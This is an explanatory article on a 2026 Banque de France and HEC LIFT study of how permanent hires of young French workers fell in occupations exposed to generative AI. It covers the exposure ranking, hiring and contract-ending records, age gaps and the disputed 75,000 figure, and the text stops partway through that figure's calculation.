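# The Banque de France study of generative AI and young people's permanent hires in France

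## What the Banque de France reported

On 8 October 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, published a blog post, No. 463 in its series, on how the job market for young people has changed since generative AI became widely available. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. French news sites covered the post within a day, mostly because it reported some 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29 in the occupations most exposed to the technology.

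Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since late 2022, hires of young people on permanent contracts have fallen further in the occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), these hires fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The researchers also report that fewer permanent contracts have been ending, and that total employment at firms that report using AI intensively does not clearly differ from that at other firms.

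In the study, an occupation's exposure is how far generative AI could perform or assist its tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. A translator whose employer forbids ChatGPT is as exposed as one who works with it all day. The finding on hires compares occupations, so it does not depend on knowing which employers have adopted the technology.

The finding on total employment compares firms by how much they use AI, and it covers employees of every age. A firm that uses AI heavily may employ both translators and warehouse staff, and a drop in the hiring of young translators could easily be too small to show in its total headcount. Young people's hires can therefore fall markedly in some occupations while headcount at the firms that use AI most remains unremarkable.

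The translation affects how strongly to read this last result. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, the English summary, says that employment levels at the two groups of firms "do not differ significantly", a word economists usually keep for the outcome of a statistical test. Banque de France's *IA générative*, the French original, has "ne s'écarte pas nettement", which is closer to "does not clearly depart from". The French wording is the safer guide. Neither version rules out a small difference.

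### Who wrote it

Antonin Bergeaud, Antoine Bertheau, Simon Bunel, Oscar Degos and Marco G. Palladino wrote the study. Bergeaud is an associate professor at HEC Paris, a French business school, and specializes in growth and innovation. According to his HEC Paris staff biography, he worked as a research economist at the Banque de France before he joined the school.

The central bank produced the post jointly with LIFT, a laboratory at HEC whose full name is Laboratoire de l'innovation et du futur du travail (laboratory of innovation and the future of work). HEC Paris (2026) announced the laboratory on 17 June 2026, less than four months before the post came out, with Bergeaud as academic director. Its programme covers the value that AI creates inside firms, the conditions for adopting it well, business models, skills, and innovation. It also plans a quarterly barometer of how far AI has spread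 through the French economy, and policy notes for companies and public officials. The fuller write-up of the findings on young people's hires is part of the laboratory's series of policy papers.

Accenture and Google support LIFT. Google sells generative AI and Accenture advises companies on using it, so both have a commercial interest in what people believe about its effect on jobs. The main result, a steep fall in the hiring of young people, does not seem to favour either of them. A sponsor would most like the result on total employment, which draws on the central bank's own survey of firms, the subject of a separate article by Genre and Parpais. The counts of hires and contract endings come from administrative records, as Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* explains.

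The central bank's name gives the post some of its weight in the press, and readers can easily give it too much. In the speech *Les enjeux de l'IA du point de vue de la Banque Centrale*, Denis Beau (2026), the bank's first deputy governor, described the Banque de France as an independent public institution of almost 9,000 people and a member of the Eurosystem (the euro area's central banks), with monetary and financial stability among its objectives. Beau speaks for the institution in a speech of that kind, whereas a signed blog post is research by the economists who signed it. The bank decided nothing by publishing the post, and "the Banque de France found" is shorthand for "five economists found, in a post on the Banque de France's website".

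### Permanent and fixed-term contracts

The post is about hires on permanent contracts, which French law treats as the normal form of employment. A permanent contract, or CDI (*contrat à durée indéterminée*), has no end date. It lasts until the employee resigns or retires, the employer dismisses the employee, or the two agree to end it. A fixed-term contract, or CDD (*contrat à durée déterminée*), ends on a set date or when a set task is done. An employer may use one only for a temporary need, such as replacing someone on leave or handling a seasonal rush.

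A permanent contract usually begins with a trial period, during which either side can end it at short notice without giving a reason. The legal maximum is two months for manual and clerical workers, three for technicians and supervisors, and four for managers and professionals (*cadres*). If the industry's agreement allows it, the employer and employee can renew the trial once, which doubles those limits. After the trial period, an employer needs a genuine and serious reason to dismiss someone, must follow a set procedure and must normally give notice. A contract that ends during the trial period still counts, in the post's terms, as one hire and one contract ending.

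A first permanent contract also helps people in their twenties rent or buy a home. Private landlords in French cities commonly ask applicants for proof of stable income, and they prefer a permanent contract. Banks similarly prefer mortgage applicants to have one, and often want the trial period to be over. Someone who earns the same salary through a string of fixed-term contracts may find it much harder to get a lease or a mortgage. A fall in permanent hires can therefore delay a young person's move out of the family home, even if they are never out of work for long.

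Dares, the labour ministry's statistics service, found that fixed-term contracts accounted for 87% of hires in 2017, excluding temporary agency work. Yet the great majority of French employees hold permanent contracts. This is possible because a permanent contract may last for decades, while one person can sign a dozen short contracts in a year, each counted as a hire. The post's finding on hires excludes those short contracts, so it does not show whether some of the young people who missed a permanent contract found a fixed-term one instead.

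### Flows and stocks

The gap between those two facts about contracts is an instance of something that runs through the whole study. A flow counts events over a period, such as the hires a firm makes in a year. A stock counts people at one moment, such as the employees on its payroll on 31 December. For permanent employees at a single firm, a simple sum ties them together:

employees at the end of the year = employees at the start + hires − contract endings

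In a hypothetical firm with 100 permanent employees, 20 leave in an ordinary year and the firm hires 20 others. The next year, only 15 leave and the firm hires 15. Hires and contract endings have both fallen by a quarter, and the firm still has 100 employees. Its existing employees have lost nothing, but five people who would have been hired a year earlier were not.

Bergeaud and colleagues describe roughly this pattern. They conclude that the first changes show up more in employees joining and leaving than in any visible drop in headcount. According to Le Monde Informatique, teams turn over more slowly as a result, so fewer jobs open up for applicants. Such a slowdown most affects people who have yet to be hired, a disproportionate number of whom are young.

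Hires and contract endings also affect each other, which makes them hard to interpret separately. When fewer people resign, employers have fewer posts to fill, and hires fall for that reason alone. Only new recruits can fail a trial period, so a firm that hires fewer people will record fewer endings a few months later. Someone who moves from one permanent job to another adds an ending at the old firm and a hire at the new one. If that person stays put, both counts drop by one but the number of people in work is unchanged, so a fall in hires does not necessarily mean a fall in employment.

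The number of permanent employees aged 21 to 29 changes with hires and contract endings, but also as some people turn 21 and others turn 30. Subtracting the fall in endings from the fall in hires therefore does not give the number of young people who have lost a place in permanent employment.

### Why November 2022

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and the study measures change from that month. Its records run from January 2019 to March 2026, covering almost four years before the release and a little over three years after it. The earlier records make it possible to check whether hiring in the exposed occupations was already diverging from hiring in other occupations before the release.

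The date is useful to researchers because generative AI became available to anyone with an internet connection from one day to the next, and French employers had no say in the timing. Generative models existed before, but few people outside the technology industry had used one. Other economists use the same date. *Avec l'essor de l'intelligence artificielle générative, l'investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026), from Insee, the French national statistics office, traces the acceleration in American companies' digital investment to late 2022 and ChatGPT's launch. In the United States, a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, looks for a sudden break in the hiring of early-career workers at the same time.

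The release date marks when the tools became available, though, and firms adopted them later and unevenly. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, more than three years after the release, and mainly in support functions. A sharp drop in hires in exposed occupations in the first weeks of 2023 would be hard to attribute to tools that hardly any employer had yet built into its work. A gap that widens slowly is easier to reconcile with the spread of the technology.

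The starting month also sets the baseline for all later comparisons. If hiring in some occupations was unusually high in late 2022, a return to normal would look like a decline. ChatGPT's release also came a few months after the European Central Bank began raising interest rates in July 2022. Higher borrowing costs make firms cautious about hiring, perhaps more so in some occupations than in others.

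### A difference between occupations

In their summary, Bergeaud and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people fell more in one group of occupations than in another. They do not write there that generative AI caused the difference. A hurried reader could still infer this from the title, which opens with "Generative AI" and goes straight on to the changes affecting young people.

Several journalists blamed AI. Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, wrote on the technology site Clubic that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Delacroix (2026), in *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés*, wrote that AI was "stealing" 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates. Both articles present a difference between occupations as something AI did. They also treat hires that never took place as existing contracts that were destroyed. Delacroix also misidentifies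 the group, because the figure covers 21-to-29-year-olds in certain occupations rather than graduates.

The headlines reached a public that was largely worried about AI's effect on jobs. Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l'emploi ?*, a French Treasury note from June, cite a survey in which 62% of French people saw AI as a risk to employment. The Treasury's economists were more cautious. In the English edition, DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), they wrote that existing studies could not determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and adoption by firms was still modest. They did see an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers. The October post is much more specific about this, identifying particular occupations, an age group and a type of contract. To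 establish the cause, one would have to know how many young people firms would have hired in the same occupations if ChatGPT had not been released.

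## How occupations were ranked by exposure to generative AI

The finding on young people's hires depends on which occupations the researchers counted as exposed. Moving accountants from one group to another would change the measured fall in hires in both groups, even though actual hiring stayed the same. No official register records how much of each occupation's work software could do, so Bergeaud and colleagues had to estimate it before comparing occupations.

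### The directory of occupations

The study's ranking started from ROME (*Répertoire opérationnel des métiers et des emplois*), a directory of occupations and skills, according to Le Monde Informatique. France Travail, the French public employment service, maintains the directory and uses it to match people with vacancies. Each entry describes what people in the occupation do, the skills they need and the settings in which they work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net.

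The French directory, ROME, has the advantage of describing jobs as they exist in France. Much research on exposure relies on O*NET, a database of American occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Economists in other countries often use its task lists, which means assuming, for example, that a pharmacy assistant in Lyon does the same tasks as one in Ohio.

Employers do not report their hires in ROME codes. French payroll declarations use an occupational classification from Insee, and the names of exposed occupations in the press closely match Insee's labels. The researchers presumably scored ROME's entries and then converted the scores to Insee's categories. Any such conversion loses some detail. For example, ROME separates medical secretaries, who spend much of the day dealing with patients, from other secretaries, but a broader category that covered both would give them the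 same score.

### From tasks to a score

The next step was to judge, task by task, what AI can do. Human experts could do this, but it would be slow. If each occupation had ten tasks, 1,500 occupations would require 15,000 judgements. Bergeaud and colleagues instead used a language model, the type of AI system that underlies ChatGPT. Le Monde Informatique reports that the model assessed how well AI could carry out different tasks, taking into account physical presence, human contact and the expertise a task requires.

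Physical presence matters because some tasks have to be done on site. A chatbot can explain how to bleed a radiator, but a person still has to do it. Human contact matters in a similar way. A bereaved family will still want to talk to the undertaker, even if software can write a passable letter of condolence.

The allowance for expertise is harder to interpret. The more expertise a task needs, the lower it should presumably score. Translating a patent, for example, takes more skill than translating a menu, and only a specialist may notice a mistake in the patent. Yet managers and professionals who carry out economic, financial or commercial studies ranked among the most exposed, though their work takes years of training. Either the allowance was small or the model rated AI so highly at analysis that the allowance hardly mattered.

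Le Monde Informatique lists these factors but does not give the formula used to combine them. The simplest method, and a common one in this kind of research, is to score every task between 0 and 1 and average the scores for each occupation. Researchers using this method would still have to decide how much weight to give physical presence.

### A translator and a nurse

An example with invented scores shows how much that decision matters. None of the numbers below come from the study. Each task starts with a score for how well AI could do it. For tasks that someone must do on site, the score then shrinks according to the weight *w* placed on physical presence:

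task score = AI capability × (1 − *w*) if the task is on site, and AI capability alone if it is not

With *w* at 0, presence makes no difference. With *w* at 1, any task that someone must do on site scores zero.

| Task (invented scores) | On site? | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translator** | | | | |
| Translate a technical manual | No | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Research terminology | No | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
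| Revise a colleague's draft | No | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agree style and deadline with a client | No | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Help a client through a factory visit | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| *Translator's average* | | *0.68* | *0.62* | *0.56* |
| **Nurse** | | | | |
| Write up patient notes | No | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Draft a care plan | No | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Explain a treatment at the bedside | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
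| Change a dressing | Yes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Watch a patient after surgery | Yes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| *Nurse's average* | | *0.50* | *0.39* | *0.28* |

The translator ranks above the nurse whatever the weight, but the order of occupations in the middle of the ranking can depend on it. Suppose a purchasing clerk does everything at a desk and averages 0.45. The clerk ranks below the nurse with no allowance for presence, but above the nurse at half weight.

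A plain average also treats every task as equally important. The nurse in the example might spend a tenth of the day on notes, a tenth on care plans and a fifth explaining treatments, with the rest split evenly between dressings and monitoring. Weighting the tasks by time spent cuts the half-weight score from 0.39 to about 0.28, as large a change as the one from half weight to full weight. This adjustment requires knowing how long each task takes, which a list of tasks does not include.

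### The two ends of the ranking

Le Monde Informatique lists word-processing operators, interpreters, translators, journalists, and economic, financial and commercial analysts among the most exposed occupations. People in these jobs mostly produce or transform text and figures. The article does not name any of the least exposed occupations, but describes them as work that depends heavily on physical presence or direct human contact, which would fit roofers, cooks and care assistants.

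The named occupations are not typical of the exposed group, which must include some much larger ones. France hires too few translators and journalists to account for 75,000 missing contracts a year, and word processors had eliminated most typing-pool jobs decades before ChatGPT.

A later article suggests which occupations ranked as most exposed. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reported on 29 November that economists from HEC Paris and the Banque de France count about 4.5 million employees as the most exposed, with accounting, administrative and secretarial staff at the top. That is about one in six of France's roughly 27 million employees. Almost 63% of the 4.5 million are women, against 49.5% of all employees. The October study came from the same institutions but may have used a different ranking or cut-off, so 4.5 million is only a rough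 indication of the size of its most exposed group.

The cut-offs matter, but Le Monde Informatique does not give them. A narrow top group would contain occupations that almost everyone agrees are exposed, but so few young recruits that its figures would vary widely from month to month. A broad one would give steadier figures but include many doubtful cases. It also matters whether the researchers divided up occupations or employees. The top quarter of a list of 1,500 occupations might hold a tenth of the workforce or half of it, depending on whether a large occupation such as secretaries falls just above or below the line.

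### Two other rankings

Bergeaud had already ranked French occupations in January 2024. *Generative AI and jobs*, a short notice from POID, a research programme at the London School of Economics, summarizes his finding that AI could directly replace only about 5% of jobs in a country like France, while automation could affect 10% to 20% of workers, many of them at management level. In *Why AI will reshuffle your work, not steal your career*, Bergeaud describes scoring French occupations by how far AI could replace people in their tasks. Earlier automation mostly threatened routine manual work, but he writes that the jobs now exposed include highly skilled ones that involve analysis, coding, reporting and design.

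The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, publishes a widely used international measure of exposure. According to Aix-Marseille Université's summary of the 2025 version, ILO researchers combined a survey with several rounds of discussion among a small group of international experts, then used the results to build an AI assistant that predicts scores for the tasks in the international classification of occupations. The index sorts exposed occupations into four levels, called gradients, and estimates the share of the world's jobs in each. Here too, an AI system does much of the scoring, but human judgements guide it. Bergeaud and colleagues may have guided their model similarly, although Le Monde Informatique mentions only the model.

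The rankings differ most clearly on which occupations are most exposed. The consultancy Roland Berger produced a study of France that draws on the ILO's earlier work from 2023. It examined 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations and found office clerks and reception staff the most exposed, whereas Bergeaud's 2024 ranking gave more prominence to managers and professionals. The task lists probably explain part of the difference. Clerks' listed tasks tend to be short and well defined, such as entering data or filing letters, so a scorer can more easily rate them as exposed than managers' vaguer tasks. A ranking that marks down tasks requiring expertise more heavily would also place clerks higher and managers and professionals lower. The October list has both word-processing operators and economic analysts near the top, so it falls somewhere between the two.

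The headline shares differ even more. Roland Berger classed a third of professional activity in France as exposed, while Bergeaud estimated that AI could replace 5% of jobs. These figures are compatible because Roland Berger's includes work that AI could affect without replacing the job. DG Trésor collected estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI ranging from 5% to 60%, so any single percentage mostly depends on how exposure is defined.

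The October study avoids much of this trouble because it needs only a ranking of occupations. The share of exposed jobs could be 5% or 60%, as long as the occupations at the top are more exposed than those at the bottom. The dispute about clerks and managers is more serious for the study because it concerns the ranking itself. Firms had been cutting secretarial work for years before ChatGPT, while the hiring of analysts tends to follow the business cycle. Hiring after 2022 could therefore have differed quite a lot between a group with many secretaries and one with many analysts, even without AI.

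One way to test whether this matters would be to sort the same hires by the ILO's ranking and see whether a similar gap appears. Le Monde Informatique mentions no such check in its account of the method. The named occupations overlap with those in other rankings, but this is reassuring only about the very top of the list, not about the large occupations further down, which probably account for most of the missing hires.

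### Exposure and use

A high score does not mean that anyone uses AI for the work. In Bergeaud's words, "exposure is not the same as impact", because a task that AI could technically take over may not be worth automating. A small firm with one part-time bookkeeper may decide that the hours saved do not justify choosing the software, checking its output and taking responsibility for its errors. The credit insurer Coface gives the same warning about its own exposure indicator, which *The next automation frontier*, by Arquié, Duthoit and Subileau, describes as a measure of technical exposure and "not net job destruction".

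Use and exposure seem to overlap. Genre and Parpais found most of the use in support functions, which normally include accounting, human resources and IT, departments that employ many people in high-scoring occupations. But the occupational ranking is the same whether a firm that reports using AI in its accounts department has one keen user there or has rebuilt the whole process.

Measuring exposure rather than use has one advantage: employers choose whether to adopt AI, but they don't choose how exposed an occupation such as translator is. A firm in difficulty might adopt AI to save money just as it stops hiring. In a comparison of adopters with non-adopters, the effect of the firm's earlier problems would then look like an effect of AI. The drawback of using exposure is that the comparison includes many employers who have changed nothing, and if AI does reduce hiring where firms use it,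 their presence makes the measured effect smaller.

### Assistance and replacement

The Banque de France definition of exposure gives an occupation the same score whether AI can perform its tasks or only assist with them, but the difference matters to someone looking for a job. A translation agency needs no translator for a text if software produces a finished translation. If the software produces a rough draft that lets translators work twice as fast, the agency may need half as many of them, or it may cut its prices, win more work and need as many as before.

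STATEC, Luxembourg's statistics office, divides workers whose jobs AI might affect into those whose tasks it could automate and those whose tasks it could assist. Its economists admit that these categories reflect the kind of exposure but not its strength, and that they ignore differences between industries within the same occupation. Researchers could use a similar split to examine whether young people's hires in France fell mostly where AI can replace people. The overall fall in the most exposed group might combine a steeper fall in some occupations with a rise in others.

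### A language model as judge

A language model asked what language models can do may overrate AI, because the text it learned from includes plenty of marketing and alarm about AI. If it added 0.1 to every score, the ranking would stay the same. Uneven errors are the bigger problem because they could change the order. The model might give overly high scores to tasks that people often discuss in connection with AI, such as writing and coding, and overly low scores to obscure tasks that AI would do just as well.

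The model's training text may also contain earlier exposure rankings and news stories about translators losing work to ChatGPT. If so, its agreement with an earlier ranking would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have drawn on that ranking. In the worst case, the model would rate an occupation as exposed partly because its training text included reports that hiring there was falling, which would make the study's finding of a fall in hiring partly circular. Nothing suggests that this happened on a large scale. A ranking made before November 2022 would avoid the problem, but it would miss much of what newer systems can do.

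The scores also go out of date. The ChatGPT of late 2022 wrote fluent text, but unlike later systems, it could not interpret photographs or work through a long computing task on its own. If the model's scores reflect AI's abilities in 2026, the study counts some occupations as exposed from the start even though the tools could do little for them in early 2023. Their hires in those first months would then tend to narrow the gap between the two groups. Scores based on AI's abilities in 2022 would leave newly exposed occupations in the other group.

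### Exposed jobs and remote work

Many of the jobs at the top of the ranking can also be done from home. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) claims in its headline that AI replaces remote workers first. The article argues that language models are best at the tasks people can do remotely, and lists writing, data processing, administration, coding and customer support.

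Occupations with high exposure scores also tend to be ones that people can do remotely, partly because the method lowers an occupation's score when its tasks require physical presence. The more weight the method gives to presence, the closer the exposure ranking comes to a ranking of remote-capable jobs. The two rankings still differ for some occupations. A psychotherapist can see patients by video, but the allowance for human contact should keep the exposure score down. A receptionist may score highly on paperwork but still have to sit at the front desk.

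The overlap between AI-exposed and remote-capable jobs does not support a claim nearly as strong as the headline's. The ranking is based on what an occupation involves, so it cannot separate people who work from home from those in the same occupation who commute every day. A fall in hires also does not mean that AI has replaced any employee, remote or otherwise. Because of the overlap, anything else that discouraged firms from hiring for remote-capable jobs after 2022 would also show up as a fall in hires in the most exposed occupations.

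## How hires and contract endings changed, by age and exposure

After ranking the occupations, the researchers had to count how many young people started and left permanent jobs at each end of the ranking. They could do this without a survey because French employers already report hires and departures to the state.

### The workforce records

Le Monde Informatique describes the source as administrative data on workforce movements (*mouvements de main-d'œuvre*). Dares publishes a series under that name, so the researchers presumably used that series or the records behind it. Dares compiles it from the *déclaration sociale nominative*, a monthly return that employers send to the social security system. The return lists each employee's date of birth, occupation, contract type and start date. When a contract ends, the employer adds the date and the reason.

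A household survey would include only a handful of newly hired translators in their twenties, too few to show whether their number was rising or falling. The monthly return that employers file should include all of them, and employers have good reason to complete it properly because it determines the contributions they owe. The occupation code is probably the least reliable entry, since an employer who picks the wrong one faces little consequence. These errors put some people in the wrong exposure group, which tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

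Dares's series covers the private sector, apart from farming, temporary work agencies and households that employ a nanny or a cleaner. The largest omission is the public sector, which has about a fifth of French employees. Leaving it out removes people from both ends of the exposure ranking, such as town hall clerks and hospital nurses. Most civil servants don't have a permanent contract in the private-sector sense anyway, because the state appoints them after a competitive examination.

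The records also leave out the self-employed, which matters for occupations such as translation, where many people work freelance. If an agency used to share its work among ten freelancers and now shares it among four, the records don't change. The measured fall in hires could therefore understate what has happened to translators.

Apprentices combine a job with study for a qualification, and nearly all of their contracts have an end date, so they do not count as permanent hires while they train. Some firms later give permanent contracts to their apprentices or fixed-term employees. Neither Le Monde Informatique nor Journal du Net reports whether the study counts these conversions as hires, given that the person already works at the firm. If it does, some of the fall in permanent hires could come from firms keeping fewer of their apprentices. If it does not, the study misses a common French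 route into a permanent job.

### Comparing November with March

The records cover 87 months, but the headline percentages compare only November 2022 and March 2026. These months fall at different times of year, and hiring is seasonal. For example, many graduates start work in September or October, and builders take on staff as the weather improves.

Suppose that the least exposed occupations normally hire 10% more people in March than in November, while the most exposed hire the same number in both. An unadjusted fall of 7.5% in the least exposed group would then be a fall of about 16% after seasonal adjustment, and roughly eight points of the gap between the groups would be due to seasonal hiring patterns. Economists know this problem well, so the researchers surely dealt with it, but the press accounts do not describe how.

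Statisticians commonly correct for seasonal swings either by estimating each group's usual seasonal pattern and removing it, or by replacing each month's figure with an average of the latest twelve months. With the second method, the headline figures would compare the year ending in November 2022 with the year ending in March 2026. Averaging also blurs the timing of any change. If hires dropped by 24% in a single month and stayed at that level, the average would fall by two points a month for a year.

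This makes it harder to judge when the two groups began to diverge. Le Monde Informatique writes that the job market is gradually closing to young people in the exposed occupations, which suggests that the gap widened slowly, but it does not say when this began. The two end points would be the same whether the whole gap opened in 2023 and then stayed constant or most of it opened in the past year. Only the second case would suggest that the gap is still growing, which would matter to a young person choosing a course of study today.

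The period before ChatGPT's release also includes only 14 months of fairly ordinary hiring, from January 2019 to February 2020, in which to check whether the two groups usually moved together. Hiring collapsed when France went into its first lockdown in March 2020, and the rebound lasted well into 2022.

### The fall in young people's hires

Journal du Net reports that young people's hires fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The published exposure gap of −20.8 percentage points is exactly the first change minus the second, so it does not adjust for differences between the groups in industry, region or pay.

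The same gap can also be written as a percentage. Suppose each group hired 1,000 young people in November 2022. By March 2026, the least exposed group would be hiring 925 and the most exposed 717. If the most exposed group had followed the other, it too would have hired 925, so 208 hires are missing. Compared with the original 1,000 hires, the shortfall is 20.8 points. Compared with the 925 expected, it is about 22.5%:

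1 − (0.717 ÷ 0.925) ≈ 0.225

Both figures are correct, but it would be wrong to say "20.8% fewer hires than in other occupations", because 20.8 is a gap in percentage points. The two figures are close here because hires in the least exposed group fell only slightly. If those hires had halved, the same 20.8-point gap would have left the most exposed group with about 42% fewer hires than expected. The relative figure is therefore better for comparing this result with those for other age groups or countries, where overall hiring may have fallen by very different amounts.

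| Ages 21 to 29, November 2022 to March 2026 | Most exposed | Least exposed | Gap in points | Most exposed relative to least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | −28.3% | −7.5% | −20.8 | −22.5% |
| Contract endings | −23% | −6% | −17 | −18% |

The least exposed occupations also saw a fall, of 7.5 points, which is a little over a quarter of the 28.3-point fall in the most exposed. Headlines that give only the 28% leave this out. Hiring was weak across France by 2026. In a July news article, *CDI en baisse, offres en recul*, Ait Kadi (2026) described fewer permanent contracts and fewer vacancies. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of this general weakness only if it affected both equally.

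The occupations in the middle of the ranking would help show whether the decline grows steadily with exposure. If their hires fell by something like 15% or 20%, it would, and the result would be hard to attribute to a few large occupations that happened to do badly. If they did as well as the least exposed occupations, the whole result would depend on the most exposed group, and a slump in secretarial or accounting work alone might be enough to produce it.

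The study compares people in their twenties at two dates and does not follow one generation through its career. Someone who was 27 in November 2022, for example, had turned 30 by March 2026 and was no longer counted. A graduate who failed to find a permanent job in 2023 may have found one in 2025, but the percentages would not show how long they waited.

### The gap at older ages

The exposure gap shrinks with age. Journal du Net reports a gap of 20.8 points for people aged 21 to 29 and 3.8 points for an older age group. The gap is the difference between the change in hires in the most exposed occupations and the change in the least exposed, so the second figure doesn't mean that older people's hires fell by 3.8%. Their hires could have fallen by 20% in the least exposed occupations and 23.8% in the most exposed, or risen slightly in both.

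This age pattern is more informative than the headline percentage because it shows that whatever happened in the exposed occupations mostly affected recruits at the start of their careers. If demand for accounting or secretarial work had only fallen overall, firms should have cut hiring in those occupations at every age, but the gap is much smaller among older people. The difference between the two gaps is 17 points, which a slump common to all ages cannot explain.

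A slump rarely affects all ages equally. Firms short of money often cancel graduate hiring first but keep replacing essential experienced staff. If AI were taking over beginners' tasks, one would expect a larger gap among the young, but an ordinary downturn in office work could also produce one.

The age groups also compete for some of the same posts. Suppose an accounting firm used to hire two people aged 25 and now hires one person aged 35 to check the software's work. In exposed occupations, young people's hires fall by two and older people's rise by one. Part of the difference between the age groups would then come from firms hiring older people instead of younger ones, so the 17 points would overstate the number of hires that had disappeared altogether.

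The age groups also do slightly different jobs. In the most exposed occupations, more of the people in their twenties may be marketing assistants, and more of those in their fifties may be long-serving secretaries. Comparing ages within a single occupation, such as accounting assistants, would remove this difference.

### Why contract endings fell as well

Le Monde Informatique reports that contract endings among people aged 21 to 29 fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. It concludes that employees are leaving their jobs less often. This is likely, but a count of endings alone cannot establish it, because the count also falls when there are fewer employees to leave. If the number of young permanent employees in the most exposed occupations had shrunk by 5%, the chance of any one of them leaving would have fallen by about 19% rather than 23%.

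Fewer hires lead to fewer endings partly because many new contracts end early. Dares found in 2015 that more than a third of permanent contracts ended within a year, some of them during the trial period. If people hired in the past year account for a third of all endings, hires fall by 28.3%, and everyone else leaves at the usual rate, endings eventually fall by about 9%. For this mechanism to produce the whole 23% fall in endings, recent recruits would have to account for about four in five endings, which is hard to believe even among people in their twenties.

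Moves between employers probably explain much of the rest, because one vacancy can set off a chain of them. When an accountant retires, for example, the firm might recruit a 40-year-old from a competitor. The competitor might then hire a 28-year-old from a third firm, which hires a graduate. The retirement leads to three hires and two further contract endings. If the first firm doesn't replace the accountant, none of these happen, although only one job is lost. A modest reduction in the number of posts can therefore cause a much larger fall in hires.

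In both groups of occupations, contract endings fell by about four-fifths as much as hires. Endings fell 23% and hires 28.3% in the most exposed occupations, compared with 6% and 7.5% in the least exposed. Rounding may account for some of the similarity. But if employers had been dismissing large numbers of young people from exposed jobs, endings there should have fallen less relative to hires. The pattern looks more like a slowdown that affected both groups and was more severe in the most exposed occupations.

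These percentages are not enough to work out whether the number of young employees rose or fell, because that also depends on how many hires and endings there were to begin with. If the most exposed occupations started with 100 of each, they would now have about 72 hires and 77 endings, a net loss of five employees. If they started with 100 hires and 80 endings, they would now have about 72 and 62, so they would still be gaining young employees, but about half as fast as before.

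### Resignations, dismissals and failed trials

The total also combines different kinds of contract endings, such as resignations for better jobs and dismissals. The table below uses invented numbers to show two ways 100 endings could fall to 77.

| Reason for the ending (invented numbers) | Before | After, quiet case | After, harsh case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Failed trial period | 20 | 14 | 12 |
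| Mutual agreement | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Dismissal | 15 | 14 | 25 |
| **Total** | **100** | **77** | **77** |

A 23% fall in contract endings could arise in two ways. Young people could mostly be staying in their jobs, perhaps because they see fewer vacancies worth leaving for. Alternatively, dismissals could rise by two-thirds while resignations fall by more than enough to offset the increase.

Actu Alt Plus' *L'IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) reports that no mass layoffs have been measured in France, which fits the quiet case better. The fall in total contract endings fits both cases. Le Monde Informatique gives only that total, but a breakdown by reason would show which case is right. The monthly returns should make such a breakdown possible, since employers have to give the reason when a contract ends.

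Separate figures for failed trials would also show whether the failure rate had changed. If failed trials fell in proportion to hires, the rate would be the same as before. A steeper fall could mean that employers with many applicants were choosing more carefully, or that recruits with few alternatives were less willing to leave. If failed trials fell by less than hires, employers would be rejecting a larger share of the young people they took on, and the hiring figures would make the situation look better than it was.

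### A possible shift to fixed-term contracts

Neither Journal du Net nor Le Monde Informatique gives a figure for fixed-term hires to compare with the fall in permanent ones. Ait Kadi reports that fixed-term contracts were becoming more common across the French job market in 2026 as permanent ones became rarer. That article covers the whole market, so it does not show that young people in exposed occupations also moved from permanent to fixed-term contracts.

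If firms hired young people on fixed-term contracts instead of permanent ones, young people would be doing as much of the work as before, with less security. An employer who expects AI to change the accounts department within two years, but doesn't know how, might still need an assistant now and hesitate to offer a permanent job. The law allows fixed-term contracts only for temporary needs, but firms have some room in deciding what counts as temporary. If fixed-term hires fell along with permanent ones, it would be more likely that firms needed fewer young people altogether.

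To compare permanent and fixed-term hires fairly, the researchers would have to count the months that young people worked under each. Adding the hires together would count a person again for each new contract. Suppose 100 permanent hires a year fall to 72, and the other 28 people each work two six-month contracts instead. Permanent hires have fallen by 28% and total hires have risen by 28% to 128, but the same 100 people are in work all year.

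## What the figure of 75,000 fewer hires a year counts

Le Monde Informatique reports that since ChatGPT's release, there have been about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations. The site attributes the figure to the study by the Banque de France and LIFT and links to LIFT's policy paper 2026-02, but does not explain the calculation. The Banque de France's summary of the blog post does not include the figure.

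### Two ways to reach 75,000

To turn a percentage into a number of hires, one has to know how many hires there were at the start. Neither Le Monde Informatique nor Journal du Net gives that number, but anyone can work backwards to it by dividing 75,000 by the right percentage. Unfortunately, there are two candidates. The researchers may have counted the whole 28.3% fall in the most exposed occupations, or only the 20.8 points by which it exceeded the fall in the least exposed:

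75,000 ÷ 0.283 ≈ 265,000 hires a year at the start

75,000 ÷ 0.208 ≈ 360,000 hires a year at the start

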